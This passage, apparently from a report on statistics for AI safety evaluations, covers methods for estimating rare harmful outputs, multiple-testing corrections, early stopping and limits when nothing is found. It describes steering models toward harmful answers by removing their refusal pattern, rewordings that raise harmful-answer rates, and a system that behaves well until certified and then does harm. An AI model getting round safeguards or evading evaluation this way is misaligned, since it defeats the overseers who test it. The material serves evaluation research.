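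Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for examples. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. We couldn't feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but we could estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

Their scoring formula, with *p* as the true rate and *q* as the estimate, was

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

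The formula penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that evaluators of a real system would not have those true rates. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. When they penalised both errors about equally, their estimator beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The pairing method could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

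### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from five open models. They used their 10,000 plain responses to each harmful request as the benchmark. To make harmful answers more common, they partly removed the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so they could calculate how likely the original and altered models each were to write a given answer. The ratio of those two probabilities is the answer's weight.

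Removing more of the refusal pattern produces more harmful answers, but these answers are less like what the original model would write, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues reduced this variation by blending the two models' predictions, or by letting the altered model start an answer and the original model finish it. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

Estimates from 1,000 altered answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. Across all tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. However, the comparison left out requests for which the plain sample contained no harmful answer, so it shows little about rates far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are much lower, including 5 in a trillion for a request to Microsoft's Phi-4. That figure may be right, or it may be too low because the altered model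 missed the most common way for Phi-4 to give a harmful answer.

### Approaching the event in stages

Another way to reach rare outcomes is to move towards them gradually. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists and chemists use to study rare changes in molecules. The researchers applied it to TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

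The procedure starts with a 100-token continuation of a story, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. Dorman and colleagues strengthened this preference in ten steps, then corrected for its effect when calculating how common each level of difficulty would be in ordinary use.

The staged method and plain sampling each used about 400 million tokens. The staged method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million plain continuations could show. But doubling the number of steps changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so these are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

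The texts scored as most difficult were often nonsense, such as one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. These texts count as background because they score high without showing that the model can write advanced prose. A search for higher scores will also find outputs that score high only because of flaws in the scoring method.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search over prompts instead of answers. Their method, RareTrap, treats a rare event as the last in a series of more common ones. They tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rare event they studied was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

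RareTrap begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small changes to those prompts, and accepts a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest of the 100 responses. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the top tenth and repeats the process.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the responses in the fourth set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

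0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such response. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have produced about 25 such responses, so RareTrap was hardly needed for this model.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They say these comparisons are evidence of RareTrap's accuracy only within the range of probabilities they covered.

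### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Evaluators can extrapolate to an event they have never observed if they can measure how close each input comes to causing it. Jones and colleagues used each request's probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour to forecast the highest *p* in a much larger set of requests.

Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They assumed the Gumbel shape, one of the three, and converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line at the high end. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

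In an invented case, the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grew tenfold. If the straight line continues, the exponent will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase, which gives about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. The first 1,000 requests can't show whether the line continues that far.

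Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

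A smaller test used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are closer to what an evaluator wants to measure. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

In all these tests, the smaller and larger sets of requests came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also did this, but it used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

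Fitting a better curve may help if the forecast is wrong because the tail bends. But if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from common inputs alone will work.

### Which methods need the model's weights

Some of these methods require the ability to inspect or alter the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training.

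| Study | Tested on | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Next token, very small models | Weights |
| Parulekar and Liu | Next token, the same small models | Weights |
| Angell and colleagues | Single answers, five open models | Weights |
| Dorman and colleagues | 100-token continuations, one small model | Ability to continue a partial text; token probabilities for some variants |
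| Jones and colleagues | Single answers, Claude models | Token probabilities or many sampled answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | Single responses, 12 models | Prompts and responses only |

Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a commercial model can therefore use RareTrap or, if they can afford the sampling, extrapolate from repeated answers. They can use the method from physics only if the developer lets them choose the point the model continues from.

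### Every estimate depends on the assumed inputs

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10 million ordinary requests but to 1 in 10 requests of a special kind, and evaluators think 1 request in 10,000 is special. They would then estimate an overall rate of about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the special requests. If special requests are actually ten times as common, the true rate is about 1 in 10,000. If the test leaves out special requests, the estimate is 1 in 10 million.

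Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewrite of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. This was the highest estimate among that request's 25 rewrites, so it overstates the effect of a typical change in wording.

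RareTrap deliberately uses artificial inputs. It draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a 40-token prompt using a second language model's vocabulary. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude and also affected comparisons between tested models. With one second model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar probabilities of falling into near-total repetition, but with another, Nemotron's probability was seven times Qwen's. Eshra and colleagues say their results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

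Even when evaluators measure a model's responses directly, an estimate of how often something will happen in use is partly modelled, because it depends on an assumed mixture of inputs. This assumption plays a role similar to the transfer factor, and any error in it is systematic. Evaluators can report a rate for each kind of input so that others can recalculate the overall rate for a different mixture. When the concern is deliberate misuse, the riskiest kind of input may matter more than the average, because attackers choose their inputs and adapt them to the model.

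### Long tasks with many steps

None of these studies tested a long task like a network intrusion. The closest task is in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where an agent has to reach a goal in a small simulated world while avoiding rare traps. Training the agent to be more predictable cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, but this changes the system instead of measuring it as it is.

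Importance sampling becomes harder as tasks get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If the weights vary independently from step to step, with a standard deviation of *c* times their mean, then over *T* steps the effective number of hits falls by a factor of

(1 + *c*²)^*T*

For 32 steps and a variation of 20%, the factor is 3.5, so 100 hits count as about 28. With a variation of 50%, the factor is about 1,260, and 100 hits are nearly useless. Altering only the first few steps keeps the factor smaller, but it makes success more common only if the model usually fails at those steps. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to models that reason before answering and to conversations with a simulated user, but did not test either extension.

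Estimating the success rate of each stage separately suits long tasks better. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, and 10% of the runs that reach one stage complete it. Evaluators could save the state of the simulated network and the model's transcript whenever a run completes a stage, then start 1,000 new runs of the next stage from those saved states. The relative error would be about 9.5% for each stage's rate and about 21% for the overall rate of 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs for the same precision, compared with 5,000 single-stage runs.

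This calculation is optimistic because it treats the new runs as independent, although many would start from the same saved state. The method also depends on choosing the right stages. If the model could skip the expected route and attack a forgotten backup server, runs heading that way might not complete the first stage, and the evaluators would never continue them. The estimate would again be too low, and the results would not reveal the error. Saving and restoring states is practical only in a simulated environment, because evaluators cannot return the live internet to an earlier state.

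Producing many severe failures on purpose can be dangerous, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns, especially if an agent can reach real systems. Extrapolation avoids this but needs a measure of how close each run came to success. Counting completed steps can mislead, because a model that often completes 20 steps may lack the one skill it needs for the next. Before relying on any of these methods to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000, evaluators could test them on intrusions that succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, where 10,000 ordinary runs would measure the rate to within about 30%.

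## Allowing for many searches, early stopping and the cost of error

In the invented example, the binomial test gave a p-value of 0.0072 for the 12 recorded successes. This is correct if the evaluators planned and ran a single test, but it greatly overstates the evidence if they looked for an excess in 40 places and reported only the strongest result.

### The strongest of many results

If there is only background and the 40 tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives a p-value of 0.0072 or lower is about

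1 − (1 − 0.0072)^40 = 0.25

So about a quarter of such evaluations would produce a result this strong from background alone. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish the local p-value, here 0.0072, from the global one, here 0.25. ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 standard deviations for the Higgs boson. Allowing for the whole range of masses in the search made the p-value about 100 times as large, which reduced the significance to 5.1 standard deviations.

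The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5% across the 40 tests, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and 0.0072 is well above that limit.

The stricter threshold also makes real signals easier to miss. With 12 control successes, the evaluators need 10 target successes to reach 0.05 but 15 to reach 0.00125. If the model adds an average of 8 successes to an average background of 4, it will record at least 10 about 76% of the time and at least 15 only 23% of the time. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in a medical journal, illustrates this objection with a heart-attack patient who goes untreated because a correction made an abnormal blood test look normal. It adds that nobody can say exactly which tests to count.

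### What counts as a search in AI testing

Five tasks, two prompts, two scorers and two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) make 40 combinations. A combination counts if the evaluators would have reported a success there, even if they never mention it. Physicists also have to decide how widely to count, because "elsewhere" could mean one analysis, all analyses of a similar kind or everything a laboratory does. Grosso and colleagues recommend correcting for the search within each analysis and stating exactly what that search covered.

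Trying many prompts is also a normal part of elicitation, so evaluators can't solve the problem by trying fewer. They can instead choose the best prompt on one set of runs and test it on new runs. The new result needs no correction for the discarded prompts, but the estimated signal will probably shrink, because the prompt was chosen partly due to luck in the first set.

The 40 tests are rarely independent. If both scorers judge the same runs and always agree, there are only 20 distinct tests, and the global p-value is 0.13. Physicists handle such overlaps by simulating background-only data many times and repeating the entire search on each simulated set. The global p-value is the share of simulated sets whose strongest result is at least as strong as the strongest result in the real data.

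AI evaluators could do something similar without a simulation by shuffling the labels "target" and "control" among their runs. They would repeat all 40 tests after each shuffle and record the smallest p-value. Each run keeps its verdicts from both scorers, so shuffling preserves the agreement between the scorers. The method assumes that background is equally common in both sets of runs, so it can't correct a wrong transfer factor. If runs on the same task depend on one another, they should be kept together and the labels shuffled among whole tasks.

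A looser correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, suits evaluators who only want to know which results deserve another look. It limits the expected share of false leads among the selected results instead of the chance of any false lead. Evaluators sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/*N*, and select the first *k* results. In a simulated search by Grosso and colleagues with 50 categories, 10 of which contained a signal, the procedure found 4.9 of the signals on average, compared with 3.4 for Bonferroni, but its chance of at least one false lead was 22%, compared with 4% for Bonferroni.

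### Stopping when something appears

Evaluators also raise the chance of a false alarm if they decide when to stop by watching the results. Suppose they make runs one at a time and stop at the first recorded success. If background alone produces successes at a rate of 0.4%, the rates they calculate will average about 2.2%, because an early lucky success ends the test before later failures can offset it.

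Repeated significance tests cause a similar problem. With normally distributed data, ten equally spaced checks at a 5% threshold give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. The effect is much smaller at the very strict thresholds physicists use.

A sequential likelihood-ratio test lets evaluators check after every run. They first fix two success rates, *p*₀ for background alone and *p*₁ for background plus the capability. After *k* successes in *n* runs, the likelihood ratio is

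(*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*)

With a background rate of 0.4% and a combined rate of 1.2%, each recorded success multiplies the ratio by 3 and each run without one multiplies it by about 0.992. The evaluators might stop and report an excess if the ratio reaches 20, or favour background alone if it falls to 1/20. Three successes in the first 40 runs would be enough to report an excess, and 372 runs without a success would be enough to favour background alone.

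This test needs no correction for repeated checks. If there is only background, the average ratio stays at 1, just as a gambler's average wealth stays constant in a fair game. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20.

If only background were present, the test would stop after roughly 770 runs on average, while a test of fixed size with 5% error rates needs about 1,300. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), where their sequential test for dangerous capabilities needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

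The result still depends heavily on the assumed background. For 12 successes in 1,000 runs, the ratio of a 1.2% rate to a 0.4% background is

3^12 × (0.988/0.996)^988 ≈ 184

If the background is 0.8%, the ratio is only

1.5^12 × (0.988/0.992)^988 ≈ 2.4

Evaluators who assume a background of 0.4% when the true background is 0.8% will wrongly report an excess about 60% of the time, not 5%. To keep that error rate to 5%, they can set *p*₀ to the highest background they consider plausible, but then they need many more runs to detect a real signal. They also have to choose *p*₁ in advance, because setting it to 1.2% after the runs gave 1.2% would exaggerate the evidence.

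Averaging likelihood ratios is also a simple way to allow for many searches. The average over all 40 tests is a valid measure of evidence, however much the tests overlap. If one test gives a ratio of 184 and the others give nearly zero, the average is about 4.6, well below 20.

### AISI's tool for stopping evaluations early

AISI has released a tool called optstop that works with its Inspect software and stops an evaluation when more runs would add little. As Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, it stops when the interval around the estimated score is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. It doesn't test for an excess. In trials with nine combinations of scoring type and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned runs, it would have saved 57 to 97% of the runs with little change in the scores.

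Stopping on precision is riskier when successes are rare, because a lack of successes so far can make the interval look narrow. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default treats the interval as five times its actual width. This rule never applied in the nine trials, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

The rule would not protect the invented example either, because its recorded success rate of 1.2% is just above the cut-off. The trials aimed for an interval 5 percentage points wide. Ignoring differences between tasks, a simple calculation gives that width after 90 runs, with about one success among them. Evaluators would need a much narrower interval to distinguish 1.2% from 0.4%. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first running the tool in a "shadow mode", which completes every planned run and only records where it would have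 stopped.

### Fixing the analysis and hiding the results

Evaluators can avoid many hidden searches by writing down their plan before they see any results. The plan should cover the claim, tasks, prompts, scorer, transfer factor, stopping rule and reasons for excluding runs. OpenAI's team similarly registered its forecasts in the deployment simulation.

Physicists often go further and hide the result from themselves until the analysis is final, a practice called blinding. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), they may examine control samples first, but the final result must exclude any data they used to tune the analysis. They also agree in advance to accept the result, whatever it is.

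Grosso and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated from a smooth curve. The experimenter picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

AI evaluators could mix transcripts from target and control runs, remove the labels and have reviewers classify them all by the same rules. This would prevent reviewers from being stricter with one set, but a transcript may still reveal which set it came from by showing that the security holes are closed. Someone also has to watch for dangerous actions during the runs, so different people should choose the analysis.

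*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent people from studying unexpected events. For example, an AI evaluator who never opens the target transcripts will not notice a leaked file. A reasonable compromise is to finish the planned analysis, then look at everything and report any later correction separately. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) accepts changes after unblinding only if it would be foolish not to make them, for example if every dark-matter candidate occurs at midnight on the same weekend of the month.

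### Why physicists ask for five standard deviations

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. The convention goes back to a survey of claimed particles that Arthur Rosenfeld published in 1968. He estimated that physicists were examining at least 100,000 potential bumps in their graphs every year. At that rate, background alone would produce several four-standard-deviation bumps a year, but a five-standard-deviation bump only about every 35 years.

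The threshold also allows for poorly known systematic errors. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if such errors dominate and are twice as large as estimated, five standard deviations become 2.5, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000. An implausible claim also needs stronger evidence, so Lyons suggests different thresholds for different searches, from three standard deviations for a process that established theory predicts to more than eight for particles that travel faster than light.

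An excess of five standard deviations above background can still be evidence against the claimed signal. In one of Lyons's examples, 10 events are expected from background alone and 100 if the signal is real, and the experiment records 31. Background alone would almost never produce 31 events, but the likelihood ratio still favours background over that signal by about 100 million to 1. Similarly, an AI evaluation can find a highly statistically significant excess that is far too small to fit the claimed capability.

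AI evaluators need protection against hidden searches and systematic errors too, but this threshold would make them miss most modest signals. If the background in the invented example were exactly 4, they would need 18 recorded successes to reach it. A model that really added 8 successes would fall short 94% of the time. With the 50% background uncertainty discussed earlier, no number of runs would be enough.

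In particle physics, missing a real signal is a less serious mistake than a false discovery, because someone will probably find the particle later, whereas a false discovery can redirect years of work. Physicists therefore require much less evidence to exclude a particle (usually 95% confidence) than to claim they have discovered one. In AI evaluations, missing a dangerous capability may be the more serious mistake, because the developer may then release the model without adequate safeguards.

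### When missing a danger costs more

Let *q* be the probability that the capability is real, *M* the harm from failing to guard against it, and *F* the cost of guarding against it unnecessarily. If the safeguards work, using them costs less on average when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > *F*/*M*

If the harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once *q* exceeds about 5%. If it initially gave the capability a 1% chance, a likelihood ratio of 184 raises that to 65%, but a ratio of 2.4 raises it only to 2.4%, which is too low to justify acting. If the initial chance was 10%, the developer should have acted before the test.

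OpenAI used a precautionary standard in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still paused any work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned tests by government agencies and independent organisations.

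The phrase gives little indication of how likely the capability is. It could describe a model with a 60% chance of having it or one with a 2% chance, and a weak test may be unable to rule out anything. OpenAI did cite Astra's strong performance in its evaluations as positive evidence. Outsiders would have learned more from a probability, or at least a likelihood ratio with its assumed background.

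The size of the possible harm is only one reason for precaution. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that successful tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so protection has to go beyond what the tests show. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety because people may add better tools to a model after its release. A developer can also easily reverse precautions such as isolated testing and restricted access, but cannot recall a stolen copy of a model.

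Acting on every weak signal also does harm. If evaluators run 40 independent tests on a harmless model at a threshold of 0.05, they have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeated false alarms would give people reason to ignore the next alarm. OpenAI wants to help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them, and delays hinder that work. Each of these harms increases *F*, and with it the evidence needed to justify acting.

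Developers can reduce the conflict by taking minor, temporary precautions while evaluators repeat the test. Physicists separate screening from confirmation, and Grosso and colleagues recommend fresh data for confirmation. In the invented example, 40 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce at most two false leads on average. Repeating the tests that produced leads, with new runs on rebuilt networks, would reduce that average to at most 0.1. A real signal of 8 would pass both stages about 57% of the time, compared with 23% for a single test at the Bonferroni threshold.

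## What can be concluded when nothing is found

Suppose the evaluators in the invented example had recorded no successes in their 1,000 target runs. They could calculate how high the model's success rate might still be, and how much the result should change anyone's mind. The result would not show that the model is unable to break into the network, since it might succeed too rarely for 1,000 runs to include a success.

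### The rule of three

If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, evaluators find the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of n independent runs succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

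Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

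When no successes are found in *n* runs, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*) if the scorer catches only a share *s* of real successes. If it catches 80% of them, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,500 runs.

The limit is also higher when runs are related. If the 1,000 runs are 20 runs on each of 50 tasks, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. This figure comes from a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. Kaur recommends such a model for related prompts.

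Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a hypothesis to be tested. Evaluators first assume that the success rate is at least as high as some threshold, and conclude that it is lower only if they see too few successes to fit that assumption. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had reported negative findings without enough statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

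Using the minimum number of runs also means allowing no successes, which fails many models that meet the standard. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the threshold, would have about a 26% chance of failing a 30,000-run test. Allowing one success requires about 47,000 runs but reduces that chance to 8%.

### Upper limits when there is background

When there is background, evaluators expect to record some successes even if the model lacks the capability. Suppose they expect 4 and record 4. To set an upper limit by simple counting, they find the average total at which they would record 4 or fewer successes only 5% of the time. That average is 9.2, and subtracting the expected background of 4 leaves an upper limit of 5.2 on the signal.

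If the evaluators had recorded no successes, the 95% upper limit on the average total would be 3.0. Subtracting the average background of 4 would give a limit of −1.0 on the signal, which is impossible. Even with no signal, a background of 4 produces zero recorded successes only 1.8% of the time, so the method excludes every possible signal, including zero. A 95% limit can be wrong in up to 5% of experiments, and the evaluators would know that this was one of them.

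Simple counting also favors a poor test. If the evaluators record nothing, the limit is 2.0 when they expected a background of 1, but only 0.1 when they expected 2.9. An evaluator with a less reliable scorer could therefore get lucky and report a more reassuring result. *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* similarly objects that such limits "do not measure the precision of the experiment".

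Particle physicists often use the CLs method instead, and AI evaluators could adopt it unchanged. It divides the probability of a count this low by the same probability under background alone:

CLs = P(count ≤ observed | signal + background) / P(count ≤ observed | background)

The evaluators exclude a signal if this ratio is below 0.05. With 4 recorded and 4 expected, a signal of 5.9 gives 0.031/0.63 = 0.05, so the limit is 5.9. With none recorded, the ratio for a signal *s* is

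e^(−(*s* + 4)) / e^(−4) = e^(−*s*)

and the limit is 3.0, the same as with no background. This is reasonable, because if the scorer recorded nothing, there were no false successes in these runs, however many the evaluators had expected.

| Recorded successes, with 4 expected from background | Limit by simple counting | Limit by CLs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
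| 8 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

According to *Experimental Status of Supersymmetry after the LHC Run-I* (2016), physicists designed CLs to avoid excluding signals that an experiment could not really have detected. Suppose the expected background is 4 events and a signal would add 0.5. The chance of recording no events is 1.1% with the signal and 1.8% without it, so an empty result hardly distinguishes the two cases. Simple counting excludes the signal because 1.1% is below the 5% threshold. CLs instead divides the first probability by the second, which gives 0.61, so it does not exclude the signal. The drawback is that CLs limits are sometimes higher than they need to be.

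Someone who claims absence has to worry that the true background is lower than estimated, which is the opposite of the worry for someone who claims an excess. If the true background is 2 instead of 4, 4 recorded successes allow a signal of up to 7.2. A cautious upper limit on the signal therefore uses the lowest plausible background.

Background also makes it much harder to exclude low rates. At 4 false successes per 1,000 runs, 30,000 runs would produce about 120. Even if the evaluators knew the expected number exactly and recorded 120 successes, they could exclude only rates above about 1 in 1,300. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 1.5 million runs, and a 2.5% error in the estimated background rate would be as large as the rate they wanted to exclude.

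Reading the logs usually takes less work. If the evaluators read all 4 recorded successes and find that none was an intrusion, the limit falls from 5.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 runs, provided they would have recognised a real one.

### How much a clean result can change a belief

Kaur asks how far a clean sheet, meaning a test with no harmful outputs, should shift belief between two particular harm rates. One comparison is between an elevated rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the likelihood ratio is

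(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, finding no harmful outputs lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only about 44%. A single harmful output would have raised it to about 61%, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

Finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence when the rates being compared are higher. With the same 520 prompts, this result is only 0.07 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate.

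If the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate *p*, getting a likelihood ratio as low as *L* from a clean sheet takes about

*n* = 2 ln(1/*L*) / *p*

prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. With 100,000 prompts, a clean sheet cannot even halve the odds of the elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety to this standard below that rate, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

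The budget of 100,000 is an assumption that suits short prompts better than long tasks. If evaluators could run only 1,000 network attacks, the boundary would be about 1 in 720. The choice of acceptable rate matters less, because comparing *p* with zero instead of half of *p* only halves the boundary.

The result also assumes independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. Counting partial successes as well would raise the rate *p*, possibly above the boundary, but the evaluators would then be measuring partial success.

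Finally, the test prompts have to represent the intended use. Kaur points out that finding no harm on one distribution of prompts gives no upper bound on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two.

### Average behaviour and worst cases

Even with representative prompts, a low average rate doesn't show that a model never does something. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, ICML) proves that claims about average performance need very different evidence from claims about every possible input.

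A random sample of tasks is enough to estimate an average, whatever happens inside the model. To estimate the average in each of many unrelated environments, evaluators need a number of tests that grows in proportion to the number of environments. If the environments overlap, the same tests can be informative about several of them, and the number needed depends mainly on how well one set of tests covers them all.

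For claims about every input, their result is negative. Imagine one model that never fails and another that fails only on a hidden block of 2*M* + 1 inputs. If there are 2^*n* possible inputs and an evaluator tries *T* of them, the chance of hitting a randomly placed block is at most about

*T*(2*M* + 1) / 2^*n*

If the tests have at most a one in four chance of hitting the block of failures, the models with and without it usually give identical results. Wu and colleagues prove that no evaluator can then estimate the number of failures to within *M*, with at least a two-thirds chance of success, for every model of this kind. For example, if inputs are 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-character password, a trillion tests would have about a 1 in 600 billion chance of hitting a block of two million failures.

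The theorem assumes that evaluators see only the model's outputs, and that the model could be any of a broad class of simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for the networks behind language models but do not prove them. They also show that testing works for one restricted class of functions, where any incorrect function is wrong on half of all inputs and a few random tests will expose it. To certify a claim about every input, evaluators therefore need reason to believe that failures cannot be confined to untested inputs.

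A system can also change after the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until it passes and then interferes with it. Suppose the attacker can raise the rate of harmful events from *c* to *v*, and the test passes an untouched system with probability at least 1 − *g*. Over *H* later tasks that nobody inspects, the expected number of additional harmful events is at least

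*H*(*v* − *c*)(1 − *g*)

A stricter statistical test cannot reduce this bound as long as untouched systems still pass equally often. The proof assumes that the attacker leaves no trace in what the evaluators observe until the system has passed, can tell when it has passed, and keeps access afterwards. It also assumes nobody can withdraw the certificate. In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with the power to withdraw permission reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the system carried out fewer tasks.

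### Planting a capability to test the evaluation

Failing to find a capability is good evidence that a model lacks it only if the evaluation would probably have found it if the model had it. Suppose an evaluation detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of models that lack it. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, which would lower a 50% prior probability that the model has the capability to about 17%.

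Kaur applies the same reasoning to expert red-teamers, who adapt each attempt to the last. If their whole campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as much evidence against danger as finding no harm in roughly 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.001. But a campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial, and evaluators have to measure the 90% on a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability.

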